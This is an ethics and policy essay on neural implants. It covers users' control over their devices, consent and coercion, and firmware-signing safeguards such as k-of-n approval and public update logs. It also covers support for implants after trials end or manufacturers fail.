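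If an implant can form part of a mind, the right might protect the implant itself, as *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests. It mentions features such as closeness to the brain and continuous interaction with mental processes. Cassinadri points out that the implant that distressed the other woman had those features too. He would extend the right only to devices the user experiences as part of herself, and would protect the person ahead of the device if the two conflict. Otherwise, a right meant to protect users might make it harder for some of them to get rid of an implant they hate.

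### Whether earlier consent to removal still counts

Consent forms for implant trials may state that surgeons will remove the device at the end. If Leggett signed such a form, one could reply to Gilbert and colleagues that she had agreed to the removal, and that the researchers implanted the device on that understanding.

*Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) accepts that such consent can be valid when someone signs the form, but denies that it settles the matter years later. Before the operation, nobody can know what it will be like to depend on the device, and a longer information sheet wouldn't change that. Zhao and Lin compare the form to an advance directive, a document in which people say how they want doctors to treat them if they later can't decide. Doctors generally don't enforce a directive against a patient who is competent and has changed her mind.

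This is a good answer to anyone who would use the form to justify surgery on an unwilling patient. Competent people can normally refuse an operation, even one they agreed to the day before. But refusing removal is different from demanding that somebody keep the implant working, and earlier consent matters more to that demand. If a company provided the two years of support it promised, a participant's change of mind doesn't by itself oblige the company to provide ten more. Leggett could have had the right to refuse surgery and still have ended up with an implant that nobody maintained.

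Zhao and Lin would separate leaving a trial from having the device removed. They would also ask participants about removal again when they have learned to control the device, when it has changed their daily lives, when the trial is about to end, and whenever they say they want to keep it or have it taken out. Before making the final decision, an ethics committee and the researchers would assess how far the participant has come to depend on the device or identify with it, whether keeping it is safe, what the participant wants, and whether continued support is realistic. If the device has become part of the participant, she could normally keep it unless it posed a serious health risk that doctors couldn't manage.

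The first step is the weakest because it relies largely on what participants say about themselves, and someone who wants to keep an implant has a good reason to say that it feels like part of her. It also risks giving less protection to people who simply find the device useful, who should be able to refuse brain surgery without claiming that the device is part of them.

### Disabling without removing

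Leggett's case involved surgery, but someone with remote access can disable an implant without operating on the user. The strongest argument against forced removal, the right to refuse surgery, then no longer applies. Objections based on the loss of function and any mental harm still apply.

How much remains depends largely on how long the device is off. Cassinadri imagines a spy who briefly takes a patient's programmer without using it. He argues that this violates the patient's cognitive liberty, because somebody else controls a tool that affects the patient's mind, but doesn't yet violate mental integrity, because it has caused no mental harm. If the patient goes without the programmer for long enough, taking it violates both. He grades mental harm by its magnitude, severity, duration and reversibility, and by how central the affected part is to the person's mental life.

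By these measures, pausing an AI agent for ten minutes is trivial, but turning off someone's speech decoder for six months is close to removing it, even though every electrode is still in place. If Leggett's implant had stayed in her head without giving warnings, she would have lost nearly everything she valued about it while still bearing the risks of an implant.

Switching off an implant can also cause permanent loss, even if the device can be switched back on. A user whose speech decoder is off for a week could miss a last conversation with a dying parent. With a stimulator, the harm may begin within minutes if symptoms rebound. So a handler needs a stronger reason the longer a stop lasts, and should have to justify continuing it as well as starting it.

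### When other people are at risk

The user's authority over the device is weakest when someone else may get hurt. Suppose Carl, knowing what stimulation does to him, leaves it on when he goes into town and begins to harass people. Those people never agreed to bear the risks of his treatment. Stopping his stimulator might seem like taking the keys from a drunk driver.

But taking someone's car keys doesn't change what happens in their brain. Stopping Carl's stimulator could leave him unable to move properly in the street and might cause more serious withdrawal. Police can restrain him as they would anyone else, and his clinic can review his settings the next day. A remote stop would be easier to justify if the pulses were causing immediate danger and nobody could reach him in time.

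The argument for outside control is stronger for machines that act outside the body. If a BCI user's robotic arm starts swinging at a carer, the carer should be able to cut the arm's power without asking permission. The decoder can keep running, so the user can still say what went wrong. A bystander should also be able to stop an exoskeleton that is about to crush someone, provided it still holds its wearer upright.

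Stopping a device because of what its user might do later is much harder to justify. Most automatic alarms about rare attacks are false, and most alarms about rare violence would be too. A mistaken stop would also punish somebody who had done nothing wrong.

Outside access also affects who is to blame. In Pugh and colleagues' version of the story, a hacker turned Carl's stimulator on, and they compare him to someone whose drink has been spiked. If Carl had knowingly left it on himself, he would be more like a drunk driver, who is responsible because he chose to drink. Pugh and colleagues warn that if undetectable hacking became common, people with DBS could no longer be sure that their actions were their own. A log that reveals any later edits to its entries would help Carl show who had started the stimulation, but not how much it had influenced his actions.

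### Agreements made before a crisis

Patients who expect a crisis to cloud their judgement can authorize others in advance to act for them. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song safely. Pugh and colleagues interpret the choice of the man with Parkinson's disease this way, since he gave up the ability to make competent decisions later to live the active life he wanted.

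A woman with OCD might make a more limited agreement. If her partner and her psychiatrist both saw signs of hypomania, the clinic could return her stimulator to fixed settings for up to three days, even if she objected at the time. Her agreement specifies a trigger, a mild action and a time limit. An agreement to "do whatever is necessary" would give the clinic the sort of arbitrary power that a master has over a slave.

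Muñoz and colleagues suggest discussing early in the consent process when doctors may intervene. They would also let patients choose someone close to them to help adjust the stimulation or find medical care.

The difficult part is deciding when the woman can cancel her agreement. If she can do so at any moment, it won't work in the crisis she made it for, but if she never can, an old decision will bind her after she has calmly changed her mind. A workable rule is to let her cancel it whenever she is competent, without anyone treating the change of mind itself as proof that she isn't. Zhao and Lin cite Hurst and Bobier, who argue that in BCI research Ulysses contracts shouldn't override competent participants who have changed their minds about removal.

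Someone other than the clinician who wants to intervene should assess the user's competence. When the user cancels the agreement, the device should also delete the clinic's permission to act. Otherwise, the clinic will still be able to act without her consent.

This rule doesn't settle a case like Betty's. She may be calm and articulate both with and without stimulation, but want opposite things in the two states. If she signs an agreement in one state, she can say in the other that it doesn't reflect what she wants. The clinic could ask her in both states, on different days, and rely on the agreement only if her answers match. If they don't match, the clinic would have to follow the ordinary law about treating people who can't decide for themselves.

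### Consent at work, in the army and in court

People who use augmentation devices at work, in the military or under a court order may not be free to refuse outside control. If they aren't, their consent does less to justify it.

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a January 2026 guide by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO, the Recommendation rules out both explicit and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. Use at work must be strictly voluntary. Employers should consult workers and decide with them, and each worker has to opt in and can opt out at any time. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, but it could influence future laws.

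A warehouse worker with an exoskeleton can opt out fairly simply by taking it off. The employer owns the machine and can reasonably lock it after a fault. But opting out may still cost the worker money if the company pays bonuses for lifting speeds that only people with exoskeletons can reach. UNESCO's rule is supposed to prevent this implicit pressure.

An implant makes this harder because the worker takes it home. Suppose a company pays for an implant that helps its staff concentrate, and keeps the power to adjust or disable it. A worker who loses her job could lose part of her mental ability on the same day, so she will hesitate to refuse a new setting. Muhl (2024) describes growing concern that employers could use such technology to monitor workers' alertness, emotions and fatigue. The Recommendation would ban employers from collecting neural data outside working hours. Rules on changing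 the device should be at least as strict, and the simplest rule would be to give employers no control over implants.

In the military, a superior's request can be hard to distinguish from an order. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists military and security use among the risks of neurotechnology. An army would have reason to want remote shutdown, since an enemy might capture a soldier along with the device. But shutting the device down could also leave a wounded soldier without its function when he most needed it. Consent would be more credible if a doctor outside the chain of command obtained it and refusing had no effect on promotion. The army would also have to give up its access when the soldier left, because a former commander shouldn't be able to control a veteran's implant.

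Court orders raise the sharpest conflict between the user's control and public safety. Researchers have proposed DBS to reduce sexual drive in people at high risk of reoffending, and Pugh and colleagues imagine authorities who want to control an offender's stimulator. The authorities could consider things the device can't sense, such as his location. The objection from autonomy is much weaker if he authorized this control. But if he accepted the implant understanding that he alone would control it, taking it over would break the terms of his consent.

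Cassinadri adds that two offenders could experience the same order differently. One might reject his own urges and feel that the device helps him be the person he wants to be, while the other might experience it as an alien force. Cassinadri argues that even if protecting the public could justify overriding the second man's cognitive liberty, the justification might fail if the stimulation caused him great mental suffering.

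Neither man's signature would be good evidence of free consent if the alternative was ten years in prison. His consent would still have some value, because he may sincerely prefer treatment to prison, but the pressure is a reason to keep the court's power narrow. A judge could require him to attend a clinic and leave the device's settings to a doctor whose duty is to the patient. Under the Recommendation, states should also make sure that nobody uses neurotechnology for social control or to force people to conform, for example because of their political opinions. A court order that went beyond preventing a specific danger to other people would come close to that.

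The Recommendation doesn't ban enhancement outright. According to Inside Privacy, it calls on states to prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use it, and to decide which uses are acceptable, which need strict conditions and which should be banned. The UNESCO guide adds that rules on enhancement shouldn't worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity.

Inside Privacy reports that people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or have others use it on them. This would support Betty's refusal, unless she lacked the capacity to decide, but it would help Leggett less, who wanted to continue. Neither Inside Privacy nor the guide mentions a right to keep an implant or a rule about who may change or stop one remotely. The right to stop is usually enough for a headset, which the user can take off and put on again, but someone who stops using an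 implant can still have a device in their head that other people can access.

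## Dividing control among the user, the clinician and the manufacturer

An implant's login checks block unauthorized people, but they don't stop authorized people from misusing their access. An engineer at the manufacturer could sign malicious firmware, a government could order the company to sign it, or a thief could steal the signing key and use it. In each case, the implant would install the firmware because the signature is valid. If every implant of a model trusts the same key, one malicious file can reach every user of that model.

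No such attack on a brain implant is publicly known, so the evidence comes from other industries. In May and June 2023, spies used one stolen key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the attackers, a group linked to China, had a key Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, the small files that prove a user has already logged in. With that key, they could sign their own tokens and get into accounts without a password.

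Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes. An implant maker should give each key one purpose and an end date, so that a key for signing debugging permissions can't also sign firmware.

Microsoft also didn't detect the intrusion. The US State Department noticed it, using a log that came only with a more expensive licence, and alerted the company. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider had taken the key when it was created. Nine months later, the company still didn't know how the attackers had got the key.

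Implants would be harder to secure after a key theft. Microsoft could block the stolen key on its own servers, but an implant checks signatures itself, so the manufacturer would have to reach every implant to withdraw a key. Attackers may also block the updates needed for repairs. In January 2026, malicious updates reached users of the eScan antivirus program through its maker's own update system and then blocked further updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The attackers had reportedly signed the malicious updates with the company's certificate. A technician can reinstall a computer's software from a disk, but a patient whose implant refused all further updates might need surgery.

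Attacks that tamper with a vendor's code or update system are still rare. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), an overview from Google's threat intelligence group, reports only a handful in 2025 and early 2026, most of them espionage against a few chosen targets.

The FDA advises that breaking into one device shouldn't reveal the keys of others, and public-key cryptography is one way to achieve this. Each implant holds its own secret key and only public keys for everyone else, so someone who took apart an explanted device could impersonate only that device. This doesn't protect against someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key, which is never stored in the implant.

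### A valid command sent to 80,000 devices

A stolen administrator account can do as much damage as a stolen key. On March 11, 2026, attackers erased laptops, phones and servers at Stryker, a US maker of surgical equipment and orthopaedic implants. Stryker (2026) told its customers that the attackers used Microsoft Intune, a legitimate tool for managing an organization's devices remotely. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* cites a report that they wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. They had first taken over an administrator's account and used it to create a new one with full powers.

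Some of those devices may have belonged to employees. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites an unnamed employee who said the attack wiped personal phones with work email on them. If so, adding an email account had given administrators the power to erase a worker's own phone. An employer that managed its workers' implants could gain similar unintended powers.

Stryker's medical products kept working during the cyberattack because they ran separately from the affected office network, according to the company's *Customer Updates* (2026). This is a good reason for implant makers to keep the systems that can command implants separate from their office networks too. The attack still affected patients, because shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations with personalized implants. Whooley's *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026) reports that Stryker had fully restored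 its operations by April 10.

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organizations to require a second administrator's approval for drastic actions such as wiping devices, a feature Intune already offers. The rule also has to cover the creation of new administrators. Otherwise, an attacker with one account could create another and use it to approve their own request. CISA's advice includes changes to administrators' roles.

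### Approval by *k* of *n* parties

Requiring a second administrator is a simple case of *k*-of-*n* approval, in which an action goes ahead only if at least *k* of *n* key holders agree. An implant can enforce this by storing *n* public keys and counting the valid signatures on a file. Alternatively, each holder can keep a share of one signing key, and any *k* of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature without assembling the whole key. This suits implants that can check only one signature, but the signature may not reveal which holders took part.

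Suppose the manufacturer, a hospital group and a patients' organization each hold a key. Each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its key and a 5% chance of being unreachable when the others need it. The table below shows the results if these events are independent. Its last row adds two more holders.

| Approvals needed | Chance of misuse per year | Chance of being unable to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
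| 1 of 3 | 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% | 0.05³ = 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298% | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01³ = 0.0001% | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | about 0.001% | about 0.12% |

Requiring two of the three holders to approve an action, rather than one, cuts the risk of misuse about a hundredfold, and the holders can still act more than 99% of the time. Requiring all three makes misuse extremely unlikely, but about one attempt in seven would fail because somebody was unreachable. Requiring three of five reduces both misuse and failed attempts compared with two of three, provided the manufacturer can find five independent holders.

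The figures are for a case in which a thief who steals one key in January can still use it with another stolen in December. The risk is lower if the holders notice thefts and replace their keys promptly.

However many people at the company must approve an update, the same file still goes to every user. If each user or clinic also has to accept it, an attacker who has all the company's keys would still need thousands of them to agree. Most users can't judge firmware and would probably accept the update, but they would do so on different days, and someone might notice a problem before the rest had installed it.

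### Key holders who fail together

Cryptocurrency companies have used *k*-of-*n* approval for years, and thieves have repeatedly found ways around it. Ronin, a network connected to the video game Axie Infinity, required five of nine keys to move funds. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how an attacker got into Sky Mavis, the game's developer, which held four of the keys. The fifth key the attacker needed belonged to the game's player organization, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, so breaching Sky Mavis was enough for the attacker to obtain all five signatures the following March.

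Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis then said it would require eight of nine approvals. If each approver were unreachable 5% of the time, a payment would fail about 7% of the time. That failure rate may be acceptable for moving money, but not for restarting a stimulator.

Even when several people must approve an action, they can all depend on one supplier. In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose transfers needed several employees' signatures. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* notes that all the signers relied on the same outside platform, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers altered its interface so that the signers saw a routine transfer while approving a different one, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. None of them checked the full details on the separate device that held the keys.

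Firmware approvers could make the same mistake if they all relied on one screen supplied by the manufacturer. A stronger check would be for each approver to build the firmware from source code on its own machine and compare the hash with that of the file it has been asked to sign. The hashes would differ if the manufacturer's build machine had added malicious code, but not if the malicious code was already in the source.

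Software inside a company can connect its staff in the same way. In October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. People have called it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the hackers infected one employee's computer through a fake job interview, then used an internal AI tool to take over two other engineers' devices. If three firmware approvers let the same AI tool control their computers, one attack on the tool could compromise all three.

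A small shared risk can greatly increase the misuse risks in the table above. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance per year that one event compromises all three holders, on top of their separate risks. The risk of misuse rises from 0.03% to 0.23% when two of the three must approve. When all three must approve, it rises to 0.20%, about 2,000 times what it was without the shared risk. Requiring the third approval then adds almost no security, but the holders are still unable to act 14.3% of the time.

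Legal or financial pressure can have the same effect as hacking. A court could order three companies in its country to sign the same file, and a clinic may hesitate to refuse a request from a manufacturer that funds its research. Choosing a key holder abroad makes one government's order less effective but exposes that key to another government. Holders who can block bad orders can also block good ones, such as a regulator's demand that a company withdraw a dangerous update.

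If an implant doesn't accept a stop command, its manufacturer can't use one to shut it down, even if a court orders it to. A government might then order the company to write new firmware that adds the command, so installing firmware should also require approval from people outside the company.

### A possible division of powers

The division below is a proposal for an implant that both records and stimulates. It leaves out emergency access, which needs its own rules.

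| Action | Who may start it | Who must approve it | Who may veto it | Who may undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read status, such as battery level | User, clinic or manufacturer | User, once, for all routine checks | User | User can end access, but copies remain |
| Read brain data | User, or an engineer on request | User, for each recording | User | Nobody can recall a copy; user can demand deletion |
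| Change settings | Clinic, or user within the clinic's limits | User, if the clinic starts it | User | User or clinic, by restoring the last approved settings |
| Install firmware | Manufacturer | Two of three key holders, then clinic and user | Clinic or user | Implant, during the trial; later the clinic, with a signed downgrade permission |
| Replace a decoder | Manufacturer or user | Manufacturer, by signing it; user, after trying it | User | User |
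| Stop an agent | User, carer, clinic, manufacturer or the agent's developer | Nobody | Nobody | User |
| Stop stimulation | User or clinic | Nobody if the user starts it; otherwise the user or someone beside them | User | User; also a named carer or the clinic, unless the user stopped it |

Actions that are hard to undo need more agreement beforehand. The user has to approve each copy of a brain recording because nobody can take a copy back. A new decoder needs less agreement because the user can return to the old one. Firmware changes need the most approvals because they can alter every other rule in the table.

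The user's veto has exceptions. A user may have agreed in advance to let the clinic change the settings during a crisis, and the moral case for a veto is weaker when other people are in danger. Refusing a firmware update can also leave a known flaw unfixed, so the clinic should explain that risk before accepting the refusal.

Stopping and restarting need different rules when a mistake in one does more harm than a mistake in the other. Wrongly stopping an AI agent usually wastes a minute, but wrongly restarting one could let a hijacked agent keep spending the user's money. Anyone with access can therefore stop the agent, but only the user can restart it.

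Wrongly stopping stimulation is usually more dangerous than failing to stop it, so the clinic needs someone else's agreement to stop it remotely. Restarting should be easier. Suppose the user, a named carer and the clinic are each unreachable 5% of the time. If restarting required two of them, about 73 in 10,000 restarts would be delayed. If any one of them could do it, about one in 10,000 would be. These figures also assume that each is unreachable independently of the others. A network failure could cut off the carer and the clinic together, so the user's own remote has to work without the internet.

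Some people want their stimulation to stay off. In the hypothetical case from Pugh's paper, Carl used stimulation only at home because of its side effects. If he switched it off himself, neither his carer nor his clinic should be able to turn it back on. When someone else is allowed to restart stimulation, the device should use the last settings the clinic approved, since the current settings may be why it stopped.

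### Controls that don't depend on a key

Malicious firmware that got past every key holder could override all the controls in the table, but it couldn't change physical parts, such as a circuit that caps the current. The manufacturer couldn't raise that cap through software either, which is a drawback if a patient later needs a stronger pulse than the designers allowed for.

Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require that users be able to block logins, remove old devices and switch off the implant's radio, which would cut off all remote access at once. These are recommendations to manufacturers and regulators, but doctors have already disabled the radios in some heart implants.

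Blocking a login would help if someone had stolen a clinician's password. Removing old devices deals with leftover permissions, like the forgotten one through which Ronin lost its fifth key, but only if the user remembers that they exist. The implant could make permissions expire unless the user renews them.

Schroder and colleagues suggest operating the switch from a phone paired with the implant over Bluetooth. This is convenient, but an attacker who controlled the phone could turn the connection back on. Instead, a sensor in the implant could cut power to the radio, without software, when someone held a magnet over the implant. Many paralysed users would need a carer to hold the magnet. BCI users need the local link to the decoder, so a switch in the receiver outside the body could block only the internet connection.

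### Public records of updates

Web browsers already rely on public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and Vanderlee and Carrera advise companies to monitor public logs for unauthorized certificates. A similar log for implant firmware is still a proposal. It would make a stolen signing key much harder to use in secret:

1. Before releasing version 8, the manufacturer adds its hash to a log that anyone can read. New entries can only go at the end.
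2. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the root, represents the whole log.
3. Several outside organizations check that no old entry has changed or disappeared, and sign and date the root.
4. The implant receives version 8 with the signed root and the few hashes that link the two. It recalculates the root and installs the firmware only if the result matches.

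Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so linking an entry to a log of 1,024 entries takes only 10 hashes, or 320 bytes. A thief with the signing key would have to publish the malicious version's hash in the log, where the manufacturer could see an entry it hadn't made. The outside signatures stop whoever runs the log from showing one version of it to the implant and another to the public.

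A log entry proves only that a release exists. If an insider added malicious code to an official release, or a court ordered the manufacturer to issue a release, the entry would look normal. Outside experts would need access to the code to find the problem. Somebody also has to watch the log. Nobody at the Ronin cryptocurrency network was tracking large withdrawals, and the company took six days to discover the theft.

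Records kept outside the company are useful after an attack too, because a company's first account may be wrong. Stryker initially said there was no malware, then reported on March 23 that the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity. Microsoft told the review board in November 2023 that its published explanation of the key theft was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

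### Waiting periods and staged release

A log is more useful if implants wait before installing the updates it lists. Programmers already wait before using new releases of publicly shared code. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend waiting at least 24 hours, and Dependabot, a widely used update tool, has waited three days by default since July 2026. In March, North Korean hackers put malicious code into axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week. Its distributors removed the bad versions within three hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them.

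Waiting to install an update works for popular software packages because many people examine new releases. Far fewer people examine implant firmware, so the manufacturer would have to pay someone independent to test new releases during the waiting period.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the testers miss something. Manufacturers can already do this from their own servers, but an attacker who controlled those servers could send a malicious version to everyone at once, so the implants would have to enforce the stages themselves. Each implant could belong to a fixed group and use the dated roots, rather than its own clock, to calculate how long a version had been in the log.

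Suppose 1% of 10,000 implants accept a version after it has been in the log for three days, another 9% after ten days and the rest after 17. If someone discovered on day six that the version was malicious, it would have reached 100 implants. But discovery can take longer. Kaspersky (2026) found in early May that installers for DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images, had contained malicious code since April 8. The installers came from the developer's own website and had valid signatures. If a malicious implant update went undetected for that long, all 10,000 implants would have accepted it.

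US law requires manufacturers to fix ordinary flaws on a regular cycle and critical ones, which could cause uncontrolled risks, as soon as possible. Delays are acceptable for regular fixes, but some urgent patches can't wait 17 days. An attacker would label a malicious update urgent, so skipping the delay should take more approvals than usual, for example four of five key holders instead of three. If each holder again has a 5% chance of being unreachable, fewer than four would be available about 2.3% of the time. The patch would then have to wait until enough holders responded or the normal delay ended.

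## Keeping devices working when a trial ends or a maker fails

Implants can outlast the trials and companies that put them in people's bodies. There may then be nobody left to write urgent patches for key holders to approve, and a device can lose functions without anyone ordering it to stop. This is called "bricking" when it happens to phones and home gadgets. Sandberg, on an Oxford ethics blog, gives the example of a bionic eye whose maker stopped supporting it.

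An abandoned implant rarely stops all at once. What it loses, and when, depends on which outside parts it needs.

| What is lost | Stimulator with fixed settings | BCI with a decoder outside the body | What could restore the function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer's server | Stimulation continues; remote programming and home updates stop | Works if the decoder runs on the user's own computer and needs no renewed permission | Software that doesn't need the server |
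| The firmware signing key | Nothing changes until someone finds a fault, which nobody can then fix | The same for the implant; the decoder may use a different key | A second key that the implant already trusts |
| The phone app | Stimulation continues, but the patient may be unable to adjust it | The implant may lose its link to the decoder | An old phone, or a new app that the implant will accept |
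| The clinic's programmer | The last settings stay, even if they no longer suit the patient | Less effect, unless the implant needs new recording settings | A compatible programmer with valid credentials |
| A charger or other outside part | A rechargeable stimulator stops when its battery is flat | The function may stop at once | A spare part |
| The implanted battery | Stimulation stops | Recording stops | Surgery and a compatible replacement |

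A patient may notice nothing for years after the company closes. The loss of the signing key is the hardest to notice, because the implant keeps working as before even though it can never receive another update.

This delay is shorter when a device depends on permissions that expire. eNeura, which sold a handheld device that treated migraine with magnetic pulses, filed for bankruptcy in August 2020, according to Neurotech Reports. The publication's *Leave No Patient Behind* (2020) describes one customer's complaint that the device had stopped working with time left on the subscription.

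### Autonomic Technologies

The Californian company Autonomic Technologies made Pulsante, a stimulator for cluster headaches, which are attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head. The implant sits behind the nose, beside a cluster of nerve cells, rather than in the brain. It has no battery, so during an attack the patient uses a handheld remote to power and control it by radio. Doctors set the stimulation with separate software that belonged to the company.

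The company closed in late 2019, and more than 700 people could no longer use the software that controlled their implants, according to Russo in the University of Basel article *Help in a technological no-man's land*. Russo says the company ran out of money, while New Atlas' *Brain implants are going obsolete, like old phones. What happens next?* attributes the closure to regulatory fraud. Neither source gives the treatment as the reason, and it had done well in placebo-controlled trials.

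An implant without a battery should last a long time, but this one lost both power and control if the patient's only remote broke. According to Neurotech Reports, a European doctor said patients had suffered devastating attacks because simple spare parts were unavailable. One user, the electrical engineer Markus Möllmann-Bohle, has kept his own device working with great effort.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Unity HA bought the technology, and its offshoot Realeve announced in August 2021 that the FDA had granted Pulsante a "breakthrough" designation. Saver and Saver (2026) write in *Neural Implants* that the purchase and the designation restored users' access to the software. Russo reported in November 2025 that most users' devices had stopped working long ago and their severe pain had returned.

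Russo's account is more convincing. A breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review of a device, but it doesn't permit sale or oblige anyone to support old units. Realeve (2023) still hoped to get FDA approval and the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, the following year. Autonomic Technologies had held a CE mark for the same device since 2012, according to MassDevice's *Autonomic Technologies wins expanded CE Mark*, so authorization didn't protect its users either.

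### Second Sight's retinal implants

Second Sight's Argus II gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sends images to a worn processing unit, and the unit drives electrodes on the retina. In 2019 the company told users that it was stopping production to concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain's visual area. In early 2020 it laid off most of its staff and began auctioning equipment. About 350 people had its implants, according to New Atlas.

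The parts worn outside the body failed first. Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds* describes a user whose processing unit shattered in November 2020 and who had to find a refurbished one by asking around. Second Sight said that it no longer offered repairs, though it had a limited stock of external parts and gave doctors "virtual support". The implanted electrodes do not work without the processing unit, even if they are undamaged.

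Years earlier, another user's system had failed suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the company's troubles. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway and was about to go down a staircase when her system beeped and shut down, according to Science Friday.

In 2022 the company merged with Nano Precision Medical to form Vivani Medical, which put the stimulation business into a subsidiary called Cortigent, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. Vivani announced plans in 2025 to spin Cortigent off. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* presents Orion as a second chance to learn from the Argus II. But a successor that develops a new implant doesn't necessarily make processing units for the old one.

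Universities have sometimes supported patients better than successor companies have. NeuroControl, which sold an implant that restored hand grasp to people with paralysed arms and legs, went out of business in 2001, leaving 250 users. Russo describes them as left without technical support. Neurotech Reports adds that Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland FES Center then supported users for many years. Neither was obliged to, and a university can help only if it has people who understand the device.

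### A wristwatch battery and an exoskeleton

Worn devices are easier to repair than implants, but their users can still be left without a working device. Michael Straight, a former jockey who was paralysed in a racing fall, had used a ReWalk exoskeleton for about ten years when it stopped working in 2024. The fault was in the battery wiring of a watch-like controller, a minor part of a machine that had cost about $100,000. 404 Media reported that September that the manufacturer, Lifeward, had declined to repair the exoskeleton because it was more than five years old. The company reversed its decision after the case attracted wide publicity.

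A competent technician with a wiring diagram and a spare part could probably have made the repair. It required no surgery, and no cryptography prevented it.

The case also shows a weakness in tying support to a device's official lifetime. A proposed definition of abandonment for neurological implants, set out in New Atlas, includes failing to provide reasonable support before the end of the labelled lifetime. A manufacturer could avoid that part of the definition by choosing a short lifetime. The definition separately covers failing to meet a user's immediate needs, such as reprogramming, and that part has no time limit.

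### When the trial ends

A solvent company can also stop supporting a device because its trial has ended. Most participants in implant trials continue to live with a deactivated implant, according to Foulkes and colleagues. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* explains that participants who benefit from a device may be unable to keep it working, because health insurers can refuse to pay for maintenance while the device is still experimental, and the developer may stop making compatible hardware or software.

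A sponsor and a participant can judge the same trial very differently. In the BROADEN trial of stimulation for severe depression, the sponsor stopped the study after the treated group did no significantly better than the control group at six months, yet 44 participants asked to keep their implants. Saver and Saver report that the sponsor had promised to pay for either removal or rechargeable batteries, but not for maintenance or further operations, which some participants couldn't afford.

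*Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* describes a trial participant with paralysed limbs who trained for a long time to control an exoskeleton through a BCI and had to give it up when the trial ended. A developer who saw this spoke of the participant's shock and loss. Another developer thought it wrong to blame companies when this happens in first-in-human studies, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit.

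Trial participants may forget what they were told about post-trial access. Saver and Saver cite a study in which about a third of implant participants couldn't recall any discussion of it, even within weeks of the consent conversation.

Researchers now plan more often for participants' access after a trial. In an international survey that Foulkes and colleagues cite, 88% of investigators said they had included a plan for such access in their submissions to ethics boards. However, a plan may be only a sentence telling participants to ask their insurer. Ethics boards also have little power once a study is finished. They can refuse to approve the same team's next study but can't make anyone replace a battery.

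### What US courts have decided

Foulkes and colleagues show that no US court has recognized a general right to keep receiving an experimental treatment. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill cancer patients from the rules that kept an unapproved drug off the market. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution gives such patients no right to experimental drugs.

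The closest cases to an abandoned brain implant concern Amgen, a drug company that stopped its trials of a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Participants had undergone surgery to have tubes fitted that carried the drug into their brains. Some believed that it was working and sued for more of it. They lost for reasons that would trouble an implant user too:

- The participants had signed consent forms with the researchers, while Amgen's contract was with the universities. Nobody had a contract that obliged Amgen to supply participants.
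- Researchers' assurances couldn't bind Amgen, because it hadn't authorized them to make promises on its behalf.
- Amgen had no fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the participants' interests ahead of its own.

An implant user could argue that her case is different from these. The Amgen participants wanted new doses of a drug whose safety was in dispute, whereas she may want only a password or a software licence for a device already in her head. Foulkes and colleagues think courts may treat implant users differently because they are unusually vulnerable, but that is still a prediction. A clear written promise from the company itself would be a much safer basis for a claim.

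### Whom section 524B binds

The FDA requires security patches under Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023. The section applies to companies seeking FDA permission to market a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. These companies must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, make patches available after sale, and provide a list of the device's software components.

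Devices authorized before section 524B took effect are exempt unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new submission. The law also doesn't cover applications to run a trial, so it doesn't yet apply to Neuralink's experimental implant. It does cover devices sold under the humanitarian exemption for rare conditions, which is how DBS is available for OCD.

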